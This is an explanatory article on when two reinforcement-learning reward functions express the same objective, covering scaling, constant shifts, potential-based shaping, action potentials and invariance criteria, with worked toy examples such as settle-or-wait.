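# When two reward functions count as the same objective

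## Rewards, returns and what it means to compare two objectives

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function is the rule that assigns a numerical reward to what the system does or brings about, and engineers use it to write down an objective. The same objective can be written down in many ways; doubling every reward, for instance, leaves the best course of action unchanged. Anyone who wants to compare two objectives, or to work out from behaviour which objective an agent pursues, therefore needs a criterion for whether two reward functions differ in substance or are two ways of writing the same objective. Several criteria are in use, and two reward functions can count as the same under one and different under another.

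### The decision process

The usual setting is the Markov decision process. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, set it out in a chapter called *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. An agent, which makes the choices, deals with an environment, which is everything outside the agent's direct control. Time runs in steps. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, a reward arrives and the environment moves to its next state. In the notation of Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, the process has six ingredients:

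- S, a finite set of states;
- A, a finite set of actions;
- τ, the dynamics, where τ(s, a) gives the probability of each next state after action a in state s;
- μ₀, the probabilities of the various starting states;
- R, the reward function, which gives a number R(s, a, s′) to each transition, that is, to a state, an action and the next state;
- γ, the discount, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of later rewards.

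One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans. Its two states are a high and a low battery. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go home to recharge. Searching on a low battery may run it flat, in which case someone has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3. Waiting uses no charge, so the robot has zero probability of going from a high battery to a low one by waiting. Skalse and colleagues call any transition with probability zero impossible and every other transition possible. A reward function can assign any number to an impossible transition, but no agent will ever collect that reward.

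"Markov" means that each state contains everything about the past that affects the future, so the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next.

A trajectory is a course of events: a state, an action, the next state, the next action and so on. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with the later ones discounted:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

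Discounting keeps this sum finite even when the process never stops. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Tasks that stop, such as a game of chess, fit the same formula if we treat the end of the game as a state that the agent never leaves and where every further reward is 0.

A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Both the policy and the dynamics can involve chance, so the natural way to measure a policy is to average over the trajectories it may produce. Four quantities express this.

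The value of a state is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy:

Vπ(s) = E[G], starting in s and following π.

The Q-function fixes the first action as well. It is the expected return of taking action a now, whatever the policy would have chosen, and following the policy afterwards:

Qπ(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ Vπ(s′)], averaging over the next state s′.

The advantage is the difference between them, and it measures how much better or worse one action is than the policy's own average in that state:

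Aπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s).

Finally, averaging the value over the possible starting states gives a single score for the whole policy:

J(π) = E[Vπ(s₀)].

The policy ordering is the ranking of all policies by J. A policy is optimal if, in every state, it takes only the best available action or a mixture of equally good ones. Every optimal policy has the highest possible J. A policy that chooses badly only in states it never visits can also have the highest possible J, even though it is not optimal, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

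### Telling and lying

The smallest process in which an objective can rank one action above another has one state and two actions. In our example, which we call tell-or-lie, an agent faces the same question at every step, whatever it did before, and either tells the truth or lies. Telling the truth earns 1, lying earns −1, and the discount is 0.9.

Always telling the truth gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and always lying gives −10. An agent that tells the truth with probability p at each step has an expected return of 20p − 10, which is 0 when p = 0.5. Because there is only one state, each policy has only one value, and J equals V.

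The Q-function and the advantage show how a single deviation from a policy changes the return. Suppose an agent that always tells the truth lies once. It gets a reward of −1 now and a return of 10 from the next step on, which is discounted to 9, so Q for lying is 8. Q for telling the truth is 10. The advantage of lying is −2, which equals the difference between the two immediate rewards because a lie in this process changes nothing that comes later.

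### What a reward may depend on

In tell-or-lie the reward is action-scored, meaning that it depends only on what the agent does and not on the state that follows. Researchers generally define reward functions on one of three domains. The narrowest is the state, as when a reward depends on whether the agent has reached the exit of a maze. The next is the pair of state and action. The widest is the full transition, which includes the next state, so the same action in the same state can receive different rewards depending on the outcome. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, allow all three but exclude rewards that depend on earlier history.

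Moving a reward from a narrow domain to a wide one is trivial. For example, a reward on states is already a reward on transitions that ignores the action and the next state. Moving from a wide domain to a narrow one takes some work, and how much is lost depends on the step.

The standard way to turn a reward on transitions, R₁(s, a, s′), into a reward on state-action pairs, R₂(s, a), is to average R₁ over the possible next states s′. Skalse and Abate observe that every policy then has the same J under both rewards, and that the optimal Q-function is also the same, but they warn that the two rewards match only for one particular set of dynamics. For example, suppose the can-collecting robot searches on a low battery and gets a reward of 2 if the search goes well and −3 if the battery dies. If the search goes well nine times in ten, the average is 1.5. If an older battery makes it go well only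 half the time, the average drops to −0.5. R₁ needs no change because it scores the two outcomes separately, but R₂ still gives the search 1.5 unless it is recomputed.

Averaging does not help convert a reward on state-action pairs into a reward on states alone, as the tell-or-lie example shows. The example has only one state, so a reward on states is a single number c, received at every step. Every policy, honest or lying, then has value 10c, whatever c is, and the reward cannot distinguish the two acts.

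Enlarging the set of states gets around this. Skalse and colleagues write that the choice of domain is "usually a formality" when someone models a task, because a process that uses the widest domain has an "equivalent" process (their quotation marks) with a narrower domain and some auxiliary states added. They note that the choice can matter when someone infers a reward from data, because they may have no data about the auxiliary states.

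Textbook advice on reward design also bears on the choice. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto recommend that a reward express what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program should earn reward for winning but not for capturing pieces, since otherwise it might find a way to capture pieces and lose the game. This advice fits tell-or-lie poorly because the designer wants the act itself, and neither act leads to a further result that could be rewarded instead.

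### Equivalence relative to a criterion

We can compute many things from a reward function, such as the return of every trajectory, the Q-function of a given policy, the policy ordering, and the set of optimal policies. Skalse and Abate call a function that computes any such thing a reward object. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are equivalent relative to a reward object f exactly when f(R₁) = f(R₂). This criterion sorts all reward functions into groups called equivalence classes, with each function in exactly one class. The sorting as a whole is called a partition.

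Under this definition, we can say whether two rewards are "the same" only after choosing f. As an analogy, suppose three examiners mark papers by Anna, Ben and Cara. The first gives them 90, 70 and 40, the second 80, 75 and 10, and the third 90, 40 and 70. If we compare the marks themselves, no two examiners agree. If we compare the order of the candidates, the first two agree but the third does not, because the third puts Cara ahead of Ben. If we compare only who came first, all three agree on Anna.

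The marks are the finest of these criteria and the name of the winner is the coarsest. A finer criterion draws more distinctions, so each group under a coarser criterion is a union of groups under the finer one. Formally, f is at least as fine as g if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). This holds whenever g can be computed from f, as an order can be computed from marks and a winner from an order. Skalse and colleagues point out that if a result is too coarse for some purpose, so is everything computed from it. For example, the marks can't be recovered from the order, so they can't be recovered from the winner's name either.

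Some criteria are neither finer nor coarser than each other. With a pass mark of 50, "who passed" and "who came first" are an example. The first and third examiners agree on the winner but pass different candidates. A fourth examiner who gave Anna 70, Ben 90 and Cara 40 would pass the same two candidates as the first examiner but name a different winner.

Rewards can be compared in the same way, with policies in place of candidates and expected returns in place of marks. A second designer of tell-or-lie might give a reward of 0 for the truth and −1 for a lie. This follows a method in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), which makes any chosen set of actions optimal by assigning 0 to them and −1 to all others. Always telling the truth then has an expected return of 0, compared with 10 under the original reward. The two rewards differ in expected returns but have the same optimal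 policies, since both make telling the truth the best action at every step.

Abel and colleagues describe comparing optimal policies as the classical view and trace it to work on potential shaping, which adds rewards without changing the optimal policies. They argue that this criterion misses some differences between reward functions. Their example is a small grid with a goal in one cell and a fire in another. One reward function gives 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and a second also subtracts 1 for entering the fire. If every move goes where the agent intends, the quickest route to the goal is best under both. But only the second scores walking into the fire lower than standing still forever. This difference matters to someone who cares how an imperfect agent fails, so Abel and colleagues propose criteria based on orderings of policies or trajectories.

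For an observer, whether two rewards count as the same depends instead on what can be observed. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) discusses inferring a reward from an expert's recorded behaviour. Two rewards that produce the same policy and the same trajectory probabilities also produce the same data, so no estimation method that uses only those data can separate them.

Skalse and colleagues connect the two concerns. Let f be what can be learned from the data and g what the user wants to compute from the reward. The data suffice if f is at least as fine as g, because any remaining ambiguity about the reward then doesn't affect g. So a coarse criterion is not in itself a defect. For someone who will only ever compute an optimal policy in the environment at hand, comparing optimal policies is exactly fine enough, and they can ignore the fire in the grid.

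### A record in place of an act

In Tell-or-lie, a reward on the original states cannot distinguish telling the truth from lying. Adding states easily fixes this. If the state includes a record of the agent's last act, a reward on states alone can assign 1 to states in which the agent has just told the truth and −1 to states in which it has just lied.

Records of this sort can be useful. Abel and colleagues show that no reward function can express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid whose states contain only the agent's position. If the state also includes the last move, a reward for repeating that move expresses the task. The record there supplies information that the reward needs and that is otherwise unavailable. In tell-or-lie, the original reward could already depend on the act, so the record adds no new information and only moves the reward from the act to a trace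 of it.

The definition of equivalence can't settle this question on its own, because it compares reward functions over the same states and actions, and the process with the record has more states than the process without it. Before applying a criterion, we have to specify which policies in the larger process correspond to which policies in the smaller one, and when the agent receives each reward. We can then ask whether a reward for having the truth on record is the same objective as a reward for telling it.

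## Scaling, shifting and potential shaping

The simplest ways to rewrite a reward function are to multiply every reward by a constant and to add a constant to every reward. Economists worked out when two utility functions are equivalent before reinforcement learning existed. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered a person who chooses between lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with stated probabilities. They showed that if her preferences meet a few consistency conditions, a utility function can assign each outcome a number so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

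Her preferences do not fix all of these numbers. Suppose she likes the beach best, hiking second and home least, and values a sure hiking trip exactly as much as a lottery with a 70% chance of the beach and a 30% chance of home. If the beach has utility 1 and home 0, hiking must have 0.7. If the beach has 50 and home 10, hiking must have 38. We can choose any utilities for the best and worst outcomes, as long as the best is higher, and her preferences then determine the rest. So two utility functions describe the same preferences over lotteries exactly when u₂ = a·u₁ + b for some a > 0 and some b. This is a positive affine transformation, like the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

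In a decision process the trajectory takes the place of the outcome and the return takes the place of the utility. Replacing every return G by aG + b leaves the policy ordering as it was. But a designer writes down rewards, not returns, so we need to know what a change to each step does to the sum. Multiplying every reward by a multiplies every return by a, so positive scaling carries over from utility theory without further conditions. Adding c to every reward adds

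c(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴺ⁻¹) = c(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ)

to the return of a trajectory that lasts N steps. If no trajectory ever stops, the addition is c/(1 − γ) for all of them and the ordering stays the same. If some trajectories stop sooner than others, a positive c adds more to the long ones, and the agent has a new reason to keep going.

A transformation that only preserves the order of individual rewards can change the objective, even without chance or early stopping. With no discount, one reward of 3 is worth less than two rewards of 2. After every reward is squared, the single reward is worth 9 and the other two total 8.

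### Settle or wait

A process with one decision can show the trouble with constants. An agent has an offer, and the state is "open" as long as the offer stands. The agent can settle, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or wait, which gives a reward of 0 and leaves the state open. The discount factor is 0.9. Settling at once has a return of 1, settling after one wait has a return of 0.9, and waiting forever has a return of 0, so the agent should settle at once.

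Adding 1 to the reward at every step changes which choice is best. Settling then brings 2, but waiting forever brings a discounted total of 10, so the agent should never settle. Any constant c above 1/9 has this effect, because 10c is then more than 1 + c. A negative constant favors shorter episodes. In this example the agent should already settle, so a negative constant only strengthens the case for it. But if settling had a reward of −1, waiting would be the better choice, and subtracting 1 from every step would reverse that, since settling would bring −2 and waiting forever −10.

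The reversal happens because settling ends the episode, and the extra 1 is not added after that. If it were added on every later step too, settling would bring 1 + 10 = 11 against 10 for waiting, and the original gap of 1 would remain.

A designer might leave the reward for settling unchanged and add a bonus only for waiting. Even a bonus of 0.2 at every step adds up to 2, which is more than the reward of 1 for settling, so again the agent should wait forever.

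Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a kind of bonus that does not have this problem. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. On every transition, add

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. The agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and gives up the potential of the state it leaves. Suppose "open" has potential 2 and the end of the episode has potential 0. Settling then changes the reward by 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2, from 1 to −1. Each wait changes it by 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2, which comes to −2 over an endless wait. Settling is still better by 1.

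| Reward function | Settle at once | Wait forever |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 |
| 1 added to every step | 2 | 10 |
| 0.2 added for each wait | 1 | 2 |
| Potential 2 on "open", 0 at the end | −1 | −2 |

Comparing the shaped rewards one step at a time is misleading. Settling gives a reward of −1 and waiting gives −0.2, but waiting is worse overall because the agent receives the −0.2 repeatedly.

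### Why shaping preserves the optimum

When a reward arrives only at the end of a long task, a learner may explore for a long time before receiving it. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to guide the learner, but these bonuses defeat the purpose if they change which policy is best.

*Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates in full both halves of the theorem by Ng and colleagues. The theorem concerns a bonus F(s, a, s′), with the states, actions and discount fixed.

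- Sufficiency: if F has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some potential Φ, then for every reward function R and all dynamics, R + F has the same optimal policies as R.
- Necessity: if F does not have this form for any Φ, then there are some reward function R and some dynamics for which no policy that is optimal under R + F is optimal under R.

The proof of sufficiency consists of writing out the bonuses along a trajectory, each with its discount:

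[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

The potential of s₁ comes in with a plus sign at one step and goes out with a minus sign at the next. The same happens to s₂, s₃ and every later state. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, because it collapses to its two ends. After N steps,

sum of bonuses = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

In a process that never stops, γᴺ shrinks towards 0 as N grows, while the potentials stay bounded because there are finitely many states. Only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every trajectory from s₀ therefore loses the same amount, whatever the agent does and wherever it goes. Averaging over trajectories gives, for any policy π,

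V′π(s) = Vπ(s) − Φ(s) and Q′π(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Φ(s),

where the dash marks the shaped process. In each state all the actions lose the same Φ(s), so the best action stays the best and the advantage does not change at all.

The equations hold for every policy, so the proof establishes more than the theorem states. Klassen (2016) notes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the theorem, that shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. A policy that falls short of the best by 0.3 still falls short by 0.3 after shaping. Shaping changes J by the average potential of the starting states, which is the same for all policies, so it preserves their entire ordering.

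Klassen derives sufficiency without using trajectories. The optimal Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to its expected reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives the Bellman equation of the shaped process, with Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) as its solution.

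Klassen also considers a designer who knows the optimal values and uses them as the potential. In settle-or-wait, the best return from "open" is 1, so settling has a shaped reward of 1 − 1 = 0 and waiting has 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. An agent can then pick the right action from the immediate reward alone. Designers rarely know the optimal values, but they can approximate them. Klassen's example is a grid where each step has a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random direction. The estimate there is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A poor estimate may slow learning, much as poor initial Q-values would, but it cannot change which policy is best.

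Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, combine scaling and shaping into one definition of equivalence. Two reward functions are equivalent if

R₂(s, a, s′) = λR₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for some λ greater than zero and some potential Φ. Equivalent rewards then have the same optimal policies for all dynamics and all starting states. The comparison with utility is close. A utility function leaves one unit and one zero point free. A reward function leaves one unit free and a separate zero point for each state from which the agent might start, except where the episode has already ended.

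### What necessity does and does not rule out

The necessity half of the theorem means that for any bonus that is not potential-based, there are a reward function and dynamics that make it fail. It does not imply that the bonus will fail on the particular task the designer has in mind.

For example, the 0.2 bonus for waiting reverses the choice when settling brings 1, but not when it brings 3, because waiting forever is worth only 2. Different dynamics can also make the bonus harmless. Suppose that after each wait the offer lapses with probability one half, which ends the episode. Always waiting is then worth 0.2/(1 − 0.45), or about 0.36, in expectation, so settling for 1 is optimal again.

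Doubling every reward never changes which policies are optimal, even though it means adding R to itself and R hardly ever has the form of potential shaping. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns a bonus that stays fixed while R varies, because the bonus added by doubling changes whenever R does. In settle-or-wait, doubling amounts to a bonus of 1 for settling. Adding that same bonus to a different reward function, where settling has a reward of −0.5, turns settling from a bad choice into the best one.

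If a bonus F is not potential shaping, it is easy to construct a reward function R and dynamics for which adding F changes the best action. Suppose that two actions lead from s to the same next state, but F is larger for one of them by d. Potential shaping would give both actions the same bonus, because it depends only on the two states. If R favours the action with the smaller bonus by d/2, that action is best under R, but the other is best under R + F.

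If the bonus does not depend on the action, write it as F(s, s′) and compare two ways of reaching the end of an episode from s. The agent can go straight there, or it can make a detour through s′. When the detour always earns the same total bonus as the direct route, we have

F(s, s′) + γF(s′, end) = F(s, end) for all s and s′.

Setting Φ(s) = −F(s, end) then shows that F is potential shaping. When the totals differ for some pair of states, consider dynamics that offer only these two routes, with R favouring the route with the smaller bonus by half the difference. Adding the bonus then reverses the choice. If s′ = s, the detour is a wait, and the result is a version of settle-or-wait.

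Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a third proof of the theorem, which shows the role of the dynamics. The proof uses the expected discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. Each departure from a state must match an arrival or a start there. With potential shaping, the terms for arrivals and departures cancel in the total bonus, leaving only the terms for starts, which no policy can influence. For a bonus of any other form, the cancellation depends on the transition probabilities. Grześ notes that such a bonus can still be harmless if its average over the next states is the same constant for every state and action.

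Suppose, for example, that a process never stops and each step ends with the flip of a fair coin. A bonus of 1 for heads and −1 for tails averages to 0 whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect which policy is optimal. If some action let the agent load the coin, the bonus could change which policy is optimal. A designer who knows the dynamics and can count on them to stay the same can therefore add rewards that the theorem doesn't allow, while one who doesn't know them is limited to potential shaping.

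### The bicycle that rode in circles

Ng and colleagues used the theorem to trace known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that do not come from a potential. In the best-known case, from 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm were training an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but "did not punish it for driving away from it", as they write in a passage that Klassen quotes. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap it collected the reward for the part of the circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

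Klassen reduces the case to a row of states with a goal at the end. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. A designer adds 3 for every step toward the goal. A step forward and a step back then give 2 − 1 = 1 in total, so without discounting, an agent that repeats the pair forever collects more than 100. Basing the bonus on potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the states along the row fixes this. A step forward still earns an extra 3, but a step back loses an extra 3, so the pair gives −2, as it did before the bonus.

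Without discounting, the rewards added by potential shaping sum to zero around any loop, just as a hiker who returns to her starting point has climbed as much as she has descended. Physicists call a force conservative if the work it does around any loop is zero. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) makes this analogy precise with a calculus on graphs in which potential shaping is a gradient.

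With discounting, the shaping rewards around a loop no longer add up to zero. One trip around a loop of n steps starting in s changes the return by γⁿΦ(s) − Φ(s), which is positive when Φ(s) is negative. If "open" has a potential of −2 and the end has a potential of 0, each wait earns an extra 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2, the same bonus that led to the wrong decision earlier. Here it is harmless because settling also earns an extra 2, so the return is 3 for settling and 2 for waiting forever. A positive bonus on every lap is therefore not enough by itself to show that the bonus is bad, since that also depends on what the agent receives when it leaves the loop.

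### Where an episode ends

The telescoping sum leaves two terms after N steps, γᴺΦ(s_N) and −Φ(s₀). The first goes to zero in a process that never stops, but remains in an episode that ends at s_N. The agent's actions influence where and when the episode ends, so the final potential acts as an extra reward for ending there.

Grześ shows the effect with an example in which one action leads from the starting state to an ending with reward 0 and the other to an ending with reward 100. If a designer carelessly gives the worthless ending a potential of 1000, the valuable ending 10 and the starting state 0, the shaped returns are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent then prefers the worthless ending whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. At a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are 900 and 109.

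Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends fixes this problem. Skalse and colleagues include this condition in their definition of a potential, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives it as the only requirement for episodes of finite length. Two weaker fixes fail. Ng and colleagues dealt with the shaping rewards an agent would earn after reaching a goal state, but the harmful term comes from the step into the goal. Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the shaping reward on that last step, but the potentials of the states just before the endings can then differ in the same way and change the agent's choice.

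In the infinite-horizon theory, an ending causes no problem if it is modelled as a state where the agent stays forever and nothing further happens. Shaping then adds γΦ(end) − Φ(end) at each later step, and with discounting these rewards add up to −Φ(end), which cancels the unwanted term. But software usually stops an episode when the agent reaches the ending, so the agent never receives them.

The same fact explains the constant shift. Gleave and colleagues observe that adding c to every reward is the same as potential shaping with Φ = c/(γ − 1) on every state. With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the potential is −10 everywhere, including at the end. The constant shift in settle-or-wait was therefore potential shaping with the wrong potential at the end. That potential of −10 lowers the return from settling by 9, so settling came to 1 + 10 − 9 = 2 instead of 11. Without discounting, no potential can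 produce a constant shift, since adding a number to every potential then leaves Φ(s′) − Φ(s) unchanged.

The rule that endings must have zero potential has one exception. If there is no discount and every policy is certain to reach an ending, all endings may share any potential C, because every episode then gains the same C. Grześ derives this from the same count of arrivals and departures. The exception doesn't hold with a discount, because an episode of N steps then gains γᴺC. When C is positive, this is larger for shorter episodes, so the agent gains by finishing sooner.

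The condition also applies to states where a time limit ends the run. If a program stops every run after 200 steps, the potential of the state reached at step 200 has to be zero, though the same state may keep its ordinary potential in the middle of another run. The potential can vary in this way because the telescoping sum also works when the potential changes with time. If the bonus is γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s), each value still cancels at the next step, provided that the designer uses the same value on arrival and on departure. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko published this extension in 2012. It matters in practice because many systems revise their guidance during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods that do this.

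### Potentials on actions

A potential on states can express the advice "it is good to be here" but not "settling is a good idea here". Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore put potentials on pairs of a state and an action, in two forms. They call one of them look-ahead advice. Its bonus uses the action a′ that the agent takes next:

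F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a).

The sum telescopes as before but leaves −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's first action. The shaped Q-function is Qπ(s, a) − Φ(s, a), so the amount subtracted depends on the action as well as the state.

In settle-or-wait, suppose an adviser who favours settling assigns it a potential of 2 and waiting a potential of 0. For an agent that would settle at the next opportunity, the true Q-values are 1 for settling now and 0.9 for waiting one step. Shaping changes these to −1 and 0.9, so an agent that picks the action with the highest shaped value will wait, the opposite of what the adviser recommended.

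According to *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), the agent must correct for this by adding the potential back and choosing the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a). In the example, this restores the values 1 and 0.9. When the potential depends only on the state, the correction is unnecessary because it would change every action's value by the same amount. Look-ahead advice therefore preserves the optimum only for an agent that uses the corrected rule. An agent that simply maximizes the shaped reward may be pursuing a different objective.

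The other form, look-back advice, uses the previous action instead of the next one:

F = Φ(sₜ, aₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)/γ.

Here the discounted shaping rewards from step t onwards add up to −Φ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)/γ, which depends only on what the agent has already done. Shaping therefore changes the value of every current action by the same amount, so the agent can compare them without a correction. If the potential before the first step counts as 0, the total return also stays the same in a process that never stops.

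The bonus in look-back advice depends on the previous state and action, so it is not a reward function on ordinary transitions unless the state records them. Also, when an episode ends, the potential of its last action remains in the return. If settling has a potential of 2, an agent that settles at once receives 1 + 2 = 3. To bring the return back to 1, the designer must subtract 2/0.9 from the reward one step after the end. Discounting reduces this subtraction to 2.

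These corrections are easy to overlook. In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method that turns arbitrary advice into a potential on actions, which the system learns while it learns the task. They claimed that the agent needs no correction if this potential starts at zero. Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed that the claim is false and that bad advice can lead the agent to a suboptimal policy. The original experiments did not reveal the error because they used good advice. In one, for example, the goal was in the bottom right corner of a 20 by 20 grid, and the advice was to go right or down. Behboudian and colleagues derived a correction that restores the guarantee, but in their tests the corrected method no longer sped up learning. They propose instead to bias the agent's choices towards the advice at first and gradually reduce the bias to zero. *Action-Dependent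 Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) repeats the general condition that an agent must remove potentials on actions from its final Q-values to be sure of keeping the original optimum.

### Adding rewards from several sources

Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant does not change the objective. But many reward functions are sums of terms, and scaling some terms without the others can change it.

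Suppose that in settle-or-wait a sales department wants deals and contributes a reward of 1 for settling, while a legal department wants time to read the contract and contributes 0.05 for each wait. Settling at once brings 1 and waiting forever brings 0.5, so the agent settles. Now the legal department multiplies its own reward by 4. An agent that served only the legal department would wait forever with either reward. But in the sum, each wait now brings 0.2 and waiting forever brings 2, so the agent stops settling. If both departments had multiplied their rewards by 4, the agent would still settle.

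Unlike rescaling, potential shaping does not affect the decision if the potential is zero at the end. When the legal department shapes its reward this way, the total reward of every trajectory from "open" changes by the same amount, and so does the sum across departments. The departments can therefore shape their rewards independently without changing which trajectory is best. Economists meet the same asymmetry when they add up several people's utilities. Changing the zero point of one person's utility does not affect which option has the highest total, but changing its unit can.

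If an agent maximizes a weighted sum of three rewards, multiplying all three by the same positive number leaves its objective unchanged, but changing the ratios between them can change it. In robotics, where designers often add several terms, choosing the weights takes effort. Jeon, Heim and colleagues write in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that designing and tuning the reward function is often the main challenge, and warn that naively formulated rewards can conflict with the behaviour the designer wants. The overall scale does matter for soft policies, which take better actions more often but give every action some probability.

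## Same returns, same ranking, same best policy

Potential shaping lowers the return of every trajectory by the potential of its starting state, but it doesn't change which policies are best. Whether it matters therefore depends on whether reward functions are compared by their returns or by their best policies. For a long list of such criteria, Skalse and colleagues worked out the exact set of transformations of a reward function that leave the result unchanged. Any two reward functions with the same result differ by a transformation in that set.

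The results below hold for fixed dynamics and a fixed discount between 0 and 1, with finitely many states and actions. To keep the statements short, we also assume that the agent can reach every state. Changing the rewards on impossible transitions doesn't affect whether two reward functions are equivalent under any of these criteria.

### Equal returns and equal preferences over lotteries

The strictest criterion here requires every trajectory that can occur from a starting state to have the same return under both rewards. Only shaping with a potential of zero in every starting state meets this criterion. Suppose the can-collecting robot always starts with a high battery, and a designer gives that state a potential of 0 and the low battery a potential of 5. With γ = 0.9, shaping adds 4.5 to the reward when the battery runs low, subtracts 0.5 for each further step on a low battery, and subtracts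 5 for recharging. If the robot runs low, searches once more and then recharges, its return changes by 4.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.81 × 5 = 0.

To see why no other transformation works, suppose R and R′ give every trajectory the same return, and a path leads to state s. Any difference between the returns under R and R′ along that path is fixed once the agent reaches s, so every continuation must cancel the same difference. The return under R minus the return under R′ is therefore the same for all continuations from s, and we call this amount Φ(s). Comparing s with the next state s′ then gives R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is potential shaping.

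Preserving preferences over lotteries (probability distributions over trajectories) allows more changes to the reward function. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies that these preferences stay the same exactly when the return changes from G to aG + b, for constants a > 0 and b. Skalse and colleagues show that these changes in return correspond to positive scaling of the reward combined with shaping whose potential is the same number k in every starting state.

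In tell-or-lie, for example, the two designers' rewards give different returns but rank all lotteries the same way. The first designer gives 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie, and the second gives 0 and −1. Halving the first designer's rewards gives returns of 5 for constant honesty and −5 for constant lying. Shaping with a potential of 5 then lowers both by 5, to 0 and −10, which are the second designer's returns.

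The potential has to be the same in all starting states because a lottery can offer one start instead of another. If the robot sometimes starts with a low battery, and the potential is 5 for those starts and 0 for high-battery starts, the return of every trajectory that starts with a low battery falls by 5 and the others stay the same. A person who preferred a particular low-battery day to a high-battery one might then prefer the high-battery day.

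### Why the order of trajectories is not enough

A weaker requirement is that two rewards rank individual trajectories in the same order. Some monotone transformations, which change the rewards but keep their order, meet this requirement. They can still change the objective under uncertainty.

Suppose an agent makes one choice and then stops. The safe option gives a reward of 2, and the gamble gives 3 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 1.5 on average, so the safe option is better. If we square every reward, the safe option is worth 4 and the gamble is worth 4.5 on average, so the gamble is better. The best policy changes even though the ranking of trajectories stays the same, because average return depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order.

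Randomness in the policy has a similar effect. If the agent can choose between rewards of 0, 2 and 3, then 3 is best before and after squaring. But a policy that flips a coin between 0 and 3 has a lower expected reward than one that always takes 2, and squaring the rewards reverses that order. So even in a deterministic environment, the order of trajectories does not determine the order of policies.

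A ranking of trajectories by return constrains the reward function more in some processes than in others. Skalse and colleagues consider a ranking of pieces of trajectories of any length, including the empty piece, whose return is 0. Apart from changes on impossible transitions, any transformation of the reward that preserves this ranking must be monotone and keep zero rewards at zero. In some processes every such transformation preserves the ranking, for instance when a positive reward arrives once and every later reward is 0. In others only positive scaling does. Suppose one action gives 1 and another gives 1.9, with a discount of 0.9. Taking the first action twice has a return of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, the same as taking the second once, and only scaling preserves this tie. For the ranking of complete trajectories, Skalse and colleagues give transformations that preserve it but do not determine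 the full set.

### Equal policy ordering

An agent chooses a policy, and the environment then decides which trajectory occurs. A criterion based on policies can therefore ignore some differences that matter for trajectories. One of these is S′-redistribution, which changes rewards across the possible next states while their average for each state and action stays the same:

E[R₂(s, a, s′)] = E[R₁(s, a, s′)] for every s and a, averaging over the next state s′.

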